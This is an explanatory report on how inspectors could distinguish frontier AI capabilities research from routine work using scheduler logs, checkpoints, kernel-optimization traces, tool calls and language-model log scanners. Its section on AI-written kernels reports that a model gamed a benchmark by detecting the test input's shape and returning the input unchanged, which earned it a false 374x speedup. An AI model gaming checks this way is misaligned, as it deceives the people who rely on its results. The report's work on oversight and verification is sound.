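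A model much smaller than frontier models is easier to rule out as frontier research if it is the final product. If it is an experiment, its size is weak evidence of how large the next model will be. The SmolLM3 team ran some ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model that it planned to release. According to Hugging Face, the developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, also ran ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model. That model used only half a billion parameters for each token, so the two teams' jobs would differ in detail, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the parameter count alone which team was preparing to train a much larger model.

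Links to earlier checkpoints help classify pruning and distillation jobs. A job that loads a large finished model and saves a smaller one is often making a cheaper version for a product. It could also be a quick way to compare designs for research, since Huang and colleagues found that testing designs with pruned models ranked them in much the same order as training each from scratch, using less data.

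Some cases cannot be decided without reading the code. Suppose two jobs at the same lab each train a 1-billion-parameter language model on the same text for the same number of GPU-hours, and each has a modified attention file. One engineer has copied a published method into a model for laptops, while the other has invented a method for the next frontier model. The configuration file might reveal the published method if it were just a setting, such as the number of attention heads that share memory. But if both engineers write new code and the record lists only the file name and version, an inspector cannot tell which method is new.

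## Repeated large training runs with evaluation loops

After settling on a design in small experiments, a team rarely trains the large model in one uninterrupted job. It trains for a while, saves a checkpoint and tests it. If the results are disappointing, the team changes the data or settings and continues from that checkpoint or an earlier one. Frontier labs work this way, but so do teams that adapt existing models for hospitals or for another language. Faulty hardware can also cause repeated runs when nobody has changed anything.

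### One cycle in the scheduler's log

The invented records below cover a few days of a large training run. The second column would not be in the log.

| Job | What it ran | GPUs | Elapsed | GPU-hours | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 | Training | 1,024 | 31 h | 31,744 | NODE_FAIL |
| 7002 | Training, resumed | 1,024 | 52 h | 53,248 | CANCELLED |
| 7003_0 to 7003_59 | Tests of a checkpoint | 1 each | 3 to 40 min | 12 in total | COMPLETED |
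| 7004 | Training on a new data mixture | 1,024 | 9 h so far | 9,216 | RUNNING |

A machine failed during job 7001, so job 7002 picked up from the last checkpoint with the same code and data. Sixty small jobs then tested a checkpoint from 7002, each on a different benchmark. These tests make up nearly all the log entries but almost none of the GPU-hours. The model did badly at mathematics, so an engineer cancelled 7002, added more mathematical text and started 7004. An inspector could learn from the log alone that a machine failed and that somebody cancelled a job, but not that only 7004 changed the training data.

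The same cycle can leave fewer entries when evaluation runs inside the training job. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a small alignment project that used two H100s for training on a Slurm cluster. Some runs reserved a third H100 in the same job to evaluate the model during training, while others used separate one-GPU jobs for evaluation. Development also involved failed and cancelled jobs, relaunches and extra ablations, so a safety project can leave the same traces as a capabilities project.

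### What filled two clusters in 2023

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) reports how often each kind of job occurred in a trace from Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center, between March and August 2023. Two clusters there, Seren and Kalos, had a total of 4,704 A100 GPUs, which the laboratory used to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters.

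| | Seren | Kalos |
|---|---|---|
| GPU jobs | 664,000 | 20,000 |
| Pretraining, share of jobs | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Pretraining, share of GPU time | 69.5% | 94.0% |

In Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but only 0.8% of GPU time, and there were about 29 evaluation jobs for every pretraining job. During pretraining, the laboratory evaluated every checkpoint on around 60 datasets, typically submitting the tests as a batch. Evaluation jobs usually used fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100, so an inspector could tell most of them apart by GPU count.

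Hu and colleagues labelled each job by type, using the division that ran it and metadata such as its name. The labels do not show why a job was run, so one labelled as pretraining might be testing a new method or finishing a model with an old one. The laboratory also served its models from a separate cluster, so pretraining would take a smaller share at a company that ran customer traffic on the same machines.

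Even the number of evaluation jobs depends on the software. In one test of a 7-billion-parameter model's programming ability, generating answers took little more than half the job. Loading the model and preparing the data took 29.5%, and the GPU was idle for the last 19% while other processors checked the model's programs. Hu and colleagues then built a system that combines small tests into one job, splits large ones, and moves the checking to jobs without GPUs. The same tests of the same checkpoint could therefore leave quite different records before and after the change.

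### Faults, repairs and deliberate changes

About 40% of jobs at Acme failed. Mistakes in scripts, such as a missing file or a value of the wrong type, caused about 73% of the failures that Hu and colleagues analysed but accounted for only 3% of the failed jobs' GPU time. Faults in chips, networks and other infrastructure caused 11% of the failures and accounted for 82% of that time.

A long pretraining job can run into several hardware faults, and the team resumes from a checkpoint after each one. This produces a series of large, similar jobs with no research purpose. Some repairs also change the data. When the loss jumped and didn't recover, Acme's software returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the next batches of data. An inspector comparing the data before and after the restart would find a difference, though nobody was running an experiment.

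A newer trace from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, separates faults from deliberate changes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents over three months that included 778,135 language model training jobs. In 9,582 of the incidents (17.3%), engineers stopped a job to adjust code or data. The rest were faults, such as GPU errors, full disks and jobs that hung, so an inspector who took interruptions as a sign of experimentation would be wrong more than 80% of the time.

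Many of the deliberate changes were also routine. Engineers often stopped jobs to make training faster, for example by combining several operations into one kernel or dividing the model differently across chips. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days because of faults and adjustments. If an inspector didn't connect those runs, a job that occupied 240,000 GPU-hours would look like 28 separate jobs averaging fewer than 9,000 each.

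Engineers can also change a job's code without creating a new job record. ByteDance's system replaces the code while the job keeps its machines, which takes about a minute, compared with 8 to 13 minutes for sending the whole job back through the scheduler. In two production runs on 9,600 GPUs, the system handled all 51 requests for code or data changes this way. It can also hold back a change until the next fault forces a restart. The log would then list a hardware fault as the reason for a restart that also introduced new training code.

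### Ordinary work with the same loop

Adapting a large model for a profession can produce job records much like those of a lab building a general-purpose model. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese medical project that had exclusive use of a cluster with 800 H100s. The team continued pretraining two public models, one from Meta with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 72 billion, then fine-tuned them to turn health records into standard medical codes.

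| | Kalos | SAKURAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General-purpose models | Medical models |
| Large jobs, defined as | Pretraining | At least 17 eight-GPU machines |
| Their share of jobs | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Their share of GPU time | 94.0% | 73.3% |

The two rows of percentages use different definitions, so the close match in the share of jobs is partly a coincidence. Still, both clusters had a few huge jobs and many small ones, and that pattern alone wouldn't show which organization was building new general-purpose models. Medical jobs could also run for a long time. Of those on 17 to 32 machines, 13.6% ran continuously for more than a week.

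In the medical project, 16.9% of jobs failed, a lower rate than Acme's, and these jobs used only 0.3% of GPU time. Jobs that people cancelled used 73.5%, which wasn't necessarily wasted. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often don't know in advance how long to train, so they set a generous limit, watch the loss and test scores, and stop the job when the model has converged or further training looks pointless. The scheduler therefore records a successful run stopped this way as cancelled, just as it does an abandoned one.

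Adapting a model to other languages involves a similar series of stages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining for Indian languages, 17,000 of fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. These figures cover only the stages that led to the released model, whereas an inspector's records would also include tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations.

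**Recommendation models** need regular retraining because users' interests change and new videos or products arrive. A company may run the same script nightly or weekly, test the new model on recent data and deploy it if it does well. These train-and-evaluate cycles are even more regular than a frontier lab's. That regularity helps an inspector, because a job that starts on schedule with unchanged code and newer click logs is probably maintenance.

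The same companies also redesign these models. Meta has published an account of how its jobs progress from exploratory training to release candidates, the versions it considers putting into service. An inspector would see many trials followed by fewer candidates, much as in an architecture search. None of the traces above covers recommendation models, so they give no rate for scheduled retraining or release candidates.

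Chatbot and coding products also have release cycles. Before each update, a team may run regression tests, a fixed set of checks that the new version still does what the old one did. If the update breaks something, the team adjusts the training data, fine-tunes again and repeats the tests. Evaluation results therefore feed back into training, which is a mark of research under the British tax guidance described earlier, but here the feedback only restores something that used to work.

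### Why size is a weaker signal

When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a more capable model. This estimate comes from a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and contributors from Google DeepMind. The essay argues that compute has since become a less reliable guide to capability.

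Each step of reinforcement learning is a small train-and-evaluate cycle that mixes inference with training, and one job may repeat it thousands of times. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest across 8,000 such steps. According to Epoch AI, this used only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. A count of training compute can also miss the rollouts if they run as separate inference jobs.

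Other work that contributes to a model may appear in separate records. With distillation, a small model benefits from compute used to train a larger one months earlier. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, generating synthetic data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. An inspector who looked only at the final training job would miss both kinds of work.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) links to a December 2026 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them "considerably less." The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The models included some that had advanced the frontier, although Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest ones may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

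AI laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks rapid algorithmic progress might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but much of it would be spread across other jobs.

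Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If it does, two labs could use the same compute and produce models of quite different ability.

The table compares these thresholds with estimates for three ordinary projects. The figure for the Indian-language model assumes that its chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The medical figure is for the run that the team used to plan the cluster, which had 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

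| Project or threshold | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Draft treaty: approval required | 10²² |
| Meta's model for choosing posts and ads | 4 × 10²² |
| Indian-language model | 8 × 10²² |
| Japanese medical model | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Draft treaty: ban | 10²⁴ |
| Anthropic's proposed US threshold | 10²⁵ |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ |

Run size is still useful evidence at the top of this range. A run above 10²⁵ FLOP would use more than 75 times as much compute as the planned medical run, so it would be hard to explain as a routine adaptation. But a run of 10²³ FLOP could serve a hospital or test a new pretraining method at a frontier lab. The table will also become outdated as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

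OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as one basis for limits on frontier models, which would account for better algorithms as well as larger runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored lower on Anthropic's combined measure of ability (137 against 149). Companies could also make the loss look worse with little downside, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining. Loss could help an inspector interpret a run, but a company might have reason to distort it if limits depended on it.

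### Following a model through its checkpoints

The most useful addition to the scheduler's log would be the checkpoint that each job loads. An inspector could then join ByteDance's 28 runs into one and add up their compute. The checkpoint records would also show where a model came from. The medical project's checkpoints trace back to public models from Meta and Alibaba, which is good evidence of adaptation. A series of runs that traces back to random starting values and occupies thousands of GPUs for months is more likely to be producing a new general-purpose model.

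The starting model is limited evidence, because a researcher can test a new training method on a public model and a product team can start from its own company's best model. A model's ancestry should also include any model that generated its training data. The log that Dean and Larsen propose lists the model for inference but not for R&D jobs, so a reviewer would have to search the code for the checkpoint that an R&D job loads.

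The next useful field is what changed between one run and the next. The table gives the most likely explanations.

| Change at restart | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None, or different machines | Hardware fault |
| Earlier checkpoint, some data skipped | Repair after a jump in loss |
| Kernels or division across chips | Faster training |
| Data mixture or length of text | Planned stage or experiment |
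| Model design or optimizer | Experiment or bug fix |

Training runs commonly have planned stages. ByteDance describes a typical pretraining run that starts with broad text, then adds more science and code, then moves to longer documents. A new data mixture is therefore weak evidence of an experiment if the configuration scheduled it from the start. It is stronger evidence if the team wrote the new mixture after seeing a test result, or started two runs from the same checkpoint with different mixtures.

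The loss can help identify changes that only affect speed. After such a change, ByteDance's engineers may go back a few steps and check that the loss repeats exactly. If it does, the new code probably hasn't altered what the model learns. An inspector making these comparisons would need a record of every code version, including those introduced while a job was running.

Some operators already collect much of this information. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a trace of 500 training jobs that includes their code, logs and hardware readings. But comparing versions by hand would be impractical on a busy cluster. *BootSeer* (2025) reports more than 28,000 jobs on a single cluster in one week.

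A team's choice of evaluations can show what it is trying to improve. If it tests every checkpoint on medical coding and selects the one that makes the fewest errors, it is probably building a medical product. A wide range of tests in mathematics, programming and reasoning may mean that a team is trying to improve general ability, but the medical team has reason to run those tests too, because training on health records can make a model worse at other things. The difference may only become clear from which changes the team keeps. The medical team only needs to reject changes that lower the general scores, while a team trying to advance the frontier would look for changes that raise them and carry those into its next large run.

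## Kernel optimization

ByteDance's engineers often stopped a training job just to make it faster, sometimes by replacing a kernel with a better one. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices or computing attention. A model runs the same kernels repeatedly, so a small speedup in one of them adds up over a long training run or a year of customer traffic. The faster kernel should give the same answers, apart from rounding, so its purpose is hard to tell from the records. A team preparing a frontier model and a team cutting a chatbot's costs may want the same kernel.

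Much of the work is about moving data. A chip has a little fast memory beside its processing units and a lot of slower memory farther away. Engineers try to fetch data before the chip needs it, or fuse several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results never go to the slow memory. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates how fast 3,957 kernel workloads, with input sizes drawn from deployed systems, could run if the hardware were the only limit. Quantization kernels, which work with numbers stored in fewer bits, had the most room for improvement and could run 35.8 times faster on average.

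New chips also create kernel work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, while the units that compute exponentials improved more slowly. Attention needs both, so the exponentials became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4, the latest in a widely used family of attention kernels, replaces many of these exponentials with polynomial approximations. Any company that moves to new chips may have to redo its kernels, whatever it uses the chips for.

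### One pass through the loop

An engineer first profiles the model to find which kernel takes the most time and what limits its speed. They then edit that kernel, compile it, check its output against a slower version known to be correct, and time it. If the new version is correct and faster, they keep it and repeat the process. The invented log below shows an AI agent doing this once.

| Time | Tool call | Result |
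|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | `ncu python bench.py` | Matrix units idle 35% of the time |
| 10:04:35 | Edit `attn.cu` | 14 lines replaced |
| 10:05:02 | `nvcc attn.cu` | Compiled in 38 s |
| 10:05:44 | `python check.py` | Largest error 0.0004: pass |
| 10:05:58 | `python bench.py --batch 8 --len 4096` | 1.71 ms (was 1.80 ms) |
| 10:06:20 | `git commit` | Saved |

Here ncu is NVIDIA's profiler and nvcc is its compiler. Some tools are much quicker. *AutoKernel* (2026), in which an agent repeats this loop by itself, takes 1 to 5 seconds to compile a kernel written in Triton, a Python-like language.

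If the agent submits each check and timing run to the scheduler, the job records will show many single-GPU jobs lasting a few seconds. If it holds one GPU all day, they will show one long job with low average use, much like a session someone forgot to close. Scheduler records alone are therefore a poor guide to kernel work, and compiler and profiler commands are a much better one.

Agents that optimize kernels use the same tools as an agent fixing a billing page. The agent in *AVO* (2026), which searched for faster attention kernels, could edit code, run shell commands, navigate the file system and look up documentation. Much of the log may be reading. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes agents at the cloud company Together AI that spent about 20% of their time reading the serving software's files. With extra research and logging tools, agents spent up to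 43% of their tool calls trying to understand the systems. The paper's title is a prompt that got better results than strategies written by experts. An inspector who found that prompt in a log would learn that the agent was working on a forward pass, but not why.

The same input shapes appear repeatedly in these logs. A shape gives the size of each dimension of the input, such as the number of sequences and their length, and the fastest code for one shape may be slow for another. The AVO paper kept the total at 32,768 tokens and tested, for example, eight sequences of 4,096 tokens and one of 32,768. Repeating a shape makes timings comparable, so it shows that someone is benchmarking but does little to identify the model the code is meant for.

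*Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes eight AI agents, each with its own B200 GPU, that rewrote FlashAttention-4. Some agents had a list of priorities, and others were free to change the code however they chose. After every timing run, a script logged the speed, the code version and a description of the change. The agents were trying to speed up attention for models that make predictions from tables of data, where the existing kernel was slow. An inspector who saw the log without the prompts or tensor shapes could easily mistake it for a record of a frontier lab's attention project.

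### The same saving for a training run and a serving fleet

Suppose attention takes 30% of the time for each step of a job, and an engineer cuts the attention kernel's running time by 20%. Each step then takes 6% less time (0.30 × 0.20). A training run that would have used a million GPU-hours now needs 940,000. A serving fleet of 10,000 GPUs can handle the same traffic with 9,400, or about 6.4% more traffic with all 10,000.

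"20% faster" can also mean that the kernel does 1.2 times as much work per second. It then takes a sixth less time, which saves 5% of the step time. Kernel papers usually report speed this way, so an inspector comparing claims needs to know which meaning a team used.

The calculation assumes that attention takes the same share of both jobs and that all of it gets faster. A kernel written for serving can also speed up training, but by less, because training has a backward pass with its own attention kernel. If the forward kernel accounts for a third of attention's time in training, speeding up that kernel alone saves 2% of the training step but still 6% of the serving step.

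Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score them. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken roughly 4 to 5% of training time. On a run of a million GPU-hours, a 1% cut would save 10,000 GPU-hours. The system also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, and Google DeepMind says that automation cut kernel work from weeks of expert effort to days of experiments.

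This is quite close to a clear case of capabilities work, since Google used the kernel to train Gemini, a frontier model. But the search records would mostly show a matrix multiplication being compiled and timed. The link to Gemini comes from how Google used the kernel after the search.

For serving, Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes agents that rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass. On a B200, the agents' version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, generated 2,118 tokens a second, compared with 1,649 for a version with hand-written megakernels, which fuse very large parts of the forward pass. The agents' version therefore generated 28% more tokens per second, or took 22% less time per token. The gain is larger than Gemini's partly because the agents optimized the whole forward pass instead of one kernel.

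### Kernels written by AI

How well AI models score on kernel optimization depends a lot on the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven models on 250 problems, from single operations to whole neural networks. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that ran on average at 0.88 times the speed of PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models. It had scored 1.43 under the benchmark's original rules.

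Most of the drop came from a fairer comparison. The original rules left off a PyTorch setting that lets the chip use its fast matrix units, so a kernel could look impressive just by using them. Stricter correctness tests accounted for the rest. One problem was to write a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The test inputs were all positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the test input's shape and returned the input unchanged. It passed the original check with a reported 374x speedup, which an inspector who trusted the log could mistake for a breakthrough.

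Zhang and colleagues did not let the models time a kernel and try again. Agents that can repeatedly time and revise their kernels have since beaten strong human-written code. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (November 2026), an agent system called KernelSeek wrote attention kernels for vLLM, an open-source serving engine. The kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the fastest available kernel on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and 1.07 times on Blackwell. By the earlier arithmetic, if attention takes 30% of a step's time, a 1.10-fold speedup shortens the step by about 2.7%.

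Companies other than frontier labs also use such systems. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes one that the data-platform company built to write and check inference kernels. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to make both training and inference about four times faster for models of the forces between atoms.

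An optimized kernel may have nothing to do with AI models. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. TPUs are Google's AI chips, so the records would show an AI agent repeatedly compiling and scoring code for AI hardware. Those records would match almost any description of kernel research that leaves out what the kernel computes.

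### Tuning that happens by itself

Automatic tuning is probably the most common innocent source of these traces. A kernel has settings that don't affect its answer, such as how large a block of data it handles at once. The best values depend on the chip and the input shape, so compilers and libraries try many of them. *tritonBLAS* (2025) explains that a programmer using Triton can list candidate settings for a kernel. The first time a program calls that kernel with a new kind of input, Triton compiles and times every candidate. An engineer who is only starting a chatbot could trigger this without knowing it.

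PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* measured the tuner in Helion, a language for writing kernels, on 11 kernels with three shapes each. The tuner tried a geometric average of about 546 variants per case and took a geometric average of 261 seconds. The 33 cases together must have involved at least 18,000 variants, with nobody changing what the kernels compute. PyTorch's *Accelerating Autotuning in Helion with Bayesian Optimization*, which describes the tuner's introduction, reports that a typical session took more than ten minutes and that complex kernels could take hours. Some variants fail to compile or time out, so a high failure rate doesn't point to a person experimenting either.

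Attention is especially slow to tune. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) counts up to 1,000 configurations for each input shape. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) cites a case in which thorough tuning of FlashAttention-2 took nearly 24 hours for each type of GPU. That is too slow to do while serving customers, so a company may tune in advance and save the results. An inspector would then see a burst of tuning when the company installs new chips or adopts a new model, and little in between.

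Tuning normally runs inside the job that needs the kernel, so the scheduler may show only a slow start. Hardware readings would show short bursts of activity, because the GPU waits while other processors compile the variants. The most informative record would be a log of compiler commands that includes a fingerprint of the kernel's source code. If hundreds of variants share the same source and differ only in their settings, a tuner almost certainly produced them, because an engineer or agent inventing a new method has to change the source at some point.

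Even this distinction is getting harder to see in other records. PyTorch's newer tuner uses a language model to suggest settings, which cuts the search to about 55 variants and 39 seconds. The prompt describes the model as an expert in tuning GPU kernels and includes the source code, the input shapes and the type of chip. After each round, the tuner sends back the timings with a request for better settings. A classifier scanning prompts for AI research could easily flag this exchange, although it is a routine step in compiling a program.

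It is unclear how often automatic tuning outnumbers deliberate kernel work on a real cluster, and the Vector Institute's count of repetitive jobs has no category for either. But a tuner can try more variants in five minutes than an engineer could write in months, so a rule that counted compile-and-time cycles would mostly flag tuners.

### Signs of what a kernel is for

A kernel for the backward pass is good evidence of training, because serving a model doesn't require gradients. These kernels also need separate engineering. FlashAttention-4's backward kernel, for instance, uses pairs of thread blocks that share work to reduce memory traffic. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from real models, includes 46 backward passes (20%). The problems in its quantization set and its set of attention kernels for serving are all forward passes.

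But ordinary training needs gradients too, whether for the insurer's fine-tuned model or Schrödinger's chemistry models. Public libraries also distribute backward kernels, so the person who writes one may have no particular model in mind. A backward kernel is therefore not much stronger evidence of frontier research than any other sign of training.

**Communication code** seems more promising, since a frontier training run has to exchange gradients among thousands of chips. However, serving software also splits models across chips, because a large model may not fit on one GPU. Together AI's compiler measures communication speed to decide how to split them. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), groups of agents optimize kernels, and the baseline for one of the four tasks combines matrix multiplication with NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. An inspector would want to know how many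 machines the code is for and whether it sends gradients. Code that combines gradients across thousands of chips is hard to explain as serving, and few ordinary projects train at that scale.

Input shapes help with the narrower question of whether a kernel is for training or inference. A kernel tuned only for generating one token at a time is for inference, but AVO's eight sequences of 4,096 tokens could be either training data or users' prompts.

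Shapes may be more useful for identifying the model. Two of AVO's tests use the attention-head arrangements of particular models in Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. An inspector could compare the shapes in a log with those of public models and look more closely at any without a match. These might belong to an unreleased frontier model, though they could also belong to a model for tabular data. A match is weaker evidence, because a lab can develop a kernel on a public model's shapes and then use it on its own models.

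The kernel's later use is the strongest sign of whether optimizing it was capabilities research. If the next big pretraining run loads the new version, the work contributed to that run, as AlphaEvolve's kernel work did to Gemini's training. If only the customer-facing servers load it, it was probably product work, at least until another team adopts the kernel.

That last condition matters because a lab's research agents and reinforcement learning rollouts can run on the same software that serves customers. Suppose rollouts take 60% of the GPU time in a lab's reinforcement learning, and a new serving kernel cuts the time per token by 22%, as in Together AI's test. The lab would save about 13% of its total reinforcement learning GPU time without changing the training code.

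The distinction would matter less under a rule that covers efficiency improvements. *Article VIII* of one draft treaty on superintelligence restricts improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use." A reviewer applying it would still have to decide whether a general-purpose attention kernel is one of those methods. Scher suggests having an AI screen code for novel training algorithms, but a kernel whose output matches the reference implementation performs the same algorithm. The AI would need separate instructions for code that is new only because it runs faster.

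With the ledger Dean and Larsen propose, a reviewer could find the experiments that produced a kernel and any training run that loaded it. But the inference entries omit the version of the serving software, so a kernel could spread from a product team's experiments to every research agent and rollout in the company without changing any field in those entries. A fingerprint of the serving software in each inference entry would let a reviewer see when that happened.

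## What tool calls and job code reveal about purpose

Agents that write kernels use the same tools as agents that fix billing pages, so an inspector who sees only the tool names can't tell which kind of agent made the calls. The arguments and results of the calls reveal much more, as does the code of any jobs the agents launch. Language models can read this material far faster than people, but there is better evidence that they can extract facts from it than that they can judge its purpose.

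### What a tool's name gives away

Richards and colleagues sorted the 28,487,431 tool calls in AgentLogs, their collection of coding-agent sessions from GitHub, by type.

| Type of call | Share |
|---|---|
| File operations (view, edit, search) | 39.9% |
| Shell commands | 37.4% |
| Setup and progress | 14.2% |
| GitHub operations, such as comments | 3.8% |
| Code review and scanning | 2.1% |
| Other | 2.6% |

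The sessions come from public projects, so they leave out AI labs' internal work. But a research agent would probably show a similar mix of tool calls, since its experiments are also code files that it runs from the command line. The same shell tool can install a spell checker or launch a pretraining run.

Looking beyond coding agents doesn't help much. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads, though downloads don't show how often agents call a tool. That category is so broad that it could include work at both a frontier lab and a company that builds websites.

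Tool names may also be getting less informative, because an inspector can infer little from the use of a tool that can do almost anything. Measured by downloads, tools that change something, rather than look things up or analyse them, grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Stein attributes this growth to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

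### The same ten calls, twice

Both traces below are invented. In the first, an agent tunes a classifier that sends customers' messages to the right support team. In the second, an agent compares a new pretraining optimizer with AdamW, a standard one. Bold type marks the details that distinguish the two traces.

| Call | Tool | Customer-service classifier | Pretraining optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
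| 1 | read_file | `train.py` | `train.py` |
| 2 | read_file | `config.yaml`: **public model, 14 labels** | `config.yaml`: **random start, 120M parameters, web text** |
| 3 | grep | "optimizer": found on line 88 | "optimizer": found on line 131 |
| 4 | edit_file | `train.py`: **learning rate halved** | `train.py`: **AdamW replaced by OptB, 46 new lines** |
| 5 | bash | `pytest`: 12 passed | `pytest`: 12 passed |
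| 6 | bash | `sbatch train.sh`: job 51202 | `sbatch train.sh`: job 51377 |
| 7 | read_file | `train.log`: **first loss 2.64** | `train.log`: **first loss 10.8** |
| 8 | bash | `python eval.py`: **91.2% sent to the right team** | `python eval.py`: **matches AdamW's loss with 8% fewer tokens** |
| 9 | edit_file | `notes.md`: **"Ready for staging"** | `notes.md`: **"Holds at 120M. Try 350M, then 1B"** |
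| 10 | bash | `git commit -m "update"` | `git commit -m "update"` |

Half of the calls don't help identify the purpose of the work. If the log kept arguments but not results, only the two edits (calls 4 and 9) would differ usefully, because the file paths and shell commands are the same. An inspector who had the results without the arguments would see the configuration, the losses and the test scores.

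The losses are useful because engineers don't choose them the way they choose file names. Before a model has learned its task, its loss is near the natural logarithm of its number of options, which is 2.64 for a model choosing among 14 teams and 10.8 for one with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A training program that reports its loss will show numbers like these even if every file has a bland name.

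Call 4 leaves the purpose uncertain, because OptB might be a published method that the agent copied, and product teams try new optimizers too. Call 8 is better evidence, since the agent is measuring how efficiently a language model learns instead of how well a product works. The plan in call 9 to test larger models is better still, but many agents would write only "done" or nothing, which would leave an honest but much less useful record.

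Even the full second trace isn't enough to show that the work is at the frontier, because a graduate student could make the same ten calls. An inspector would also need to know whose cluster this was and what the 1-billion-parameter test led to.

### Having a language model label the sessions

An inspector with millions of sessions to sort would need software to do most of the reading. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build and check such software, which it calls a scanner. Its worked example looks for agents that refuse a task, but most of the advice would also apply to detecting research.

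A simple keyword search takes the least compute of any scanner, and it was tried first. It looked for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed refusals phrased in other ways. In a scan for research, keywords would also produce false alarms, since the word "optimizer" appears in both invented traces.

A language model can use more context if the calls are grouped properly. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and distinguished logs of individual calls from logs that tie the calls to one run of an agent. With only logs of individual calls, someone would have to reconstruct the run from times and user names, and it is easy to make mistakes when one user has twenty agents working at once. The logs also need separate links for calls that cross from one agent to another.

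The next step is to shorten the material, since a single command can produce thousands of lines of output. Dubois and colleagues suggest breaking long transcripts into chunks because language models often struggle with them and may miss things in the middle. The scanner can summarize each chunk and combine the summaries. It should cite the calls behind each statement, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. A summary can also be accurate but omit the one edit that matters, as "updated the training script and ran tests" would for the second trace.

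The scanner then compares the summary with a written definition. This could be Dean and Larsen's or Westover and Sheffield's, but the published version of either would need more detail. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every category, with examples of what does and doesn't belong, and adding an "other" category for unforeseen cases. They also suggest asking for an explanation before the label. For the second trace, a good answer might be: "The agent compared a new optimizer with AdamW on a language model trained from scratch (calls 2, 4 and 8) and planned larger tests (call 9). Capabilities research."

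The scanner needs some information that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues add relevant outside information to a log, such as the intended solution when they want to detect cheating. For this scanner, the added information might be a list of each team's projects or a record of which models have loaded a given piece of code. An inspector would want to be careful with a list the company wrote, since it may repeat the label the scanner is supposed to check.

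A simple random sample isn't enough for checking the labels by hand when research sessions are rare. If 1% of sessions are research, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to measure how well the scanner detects research. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling separately from each label and from the cases where the scanner was unsure. The sample has to include sessions the scanner labeled ordinary, so that reviewers can find research it missed. They also advise hiding the scanner's answers from the people who label the sample.

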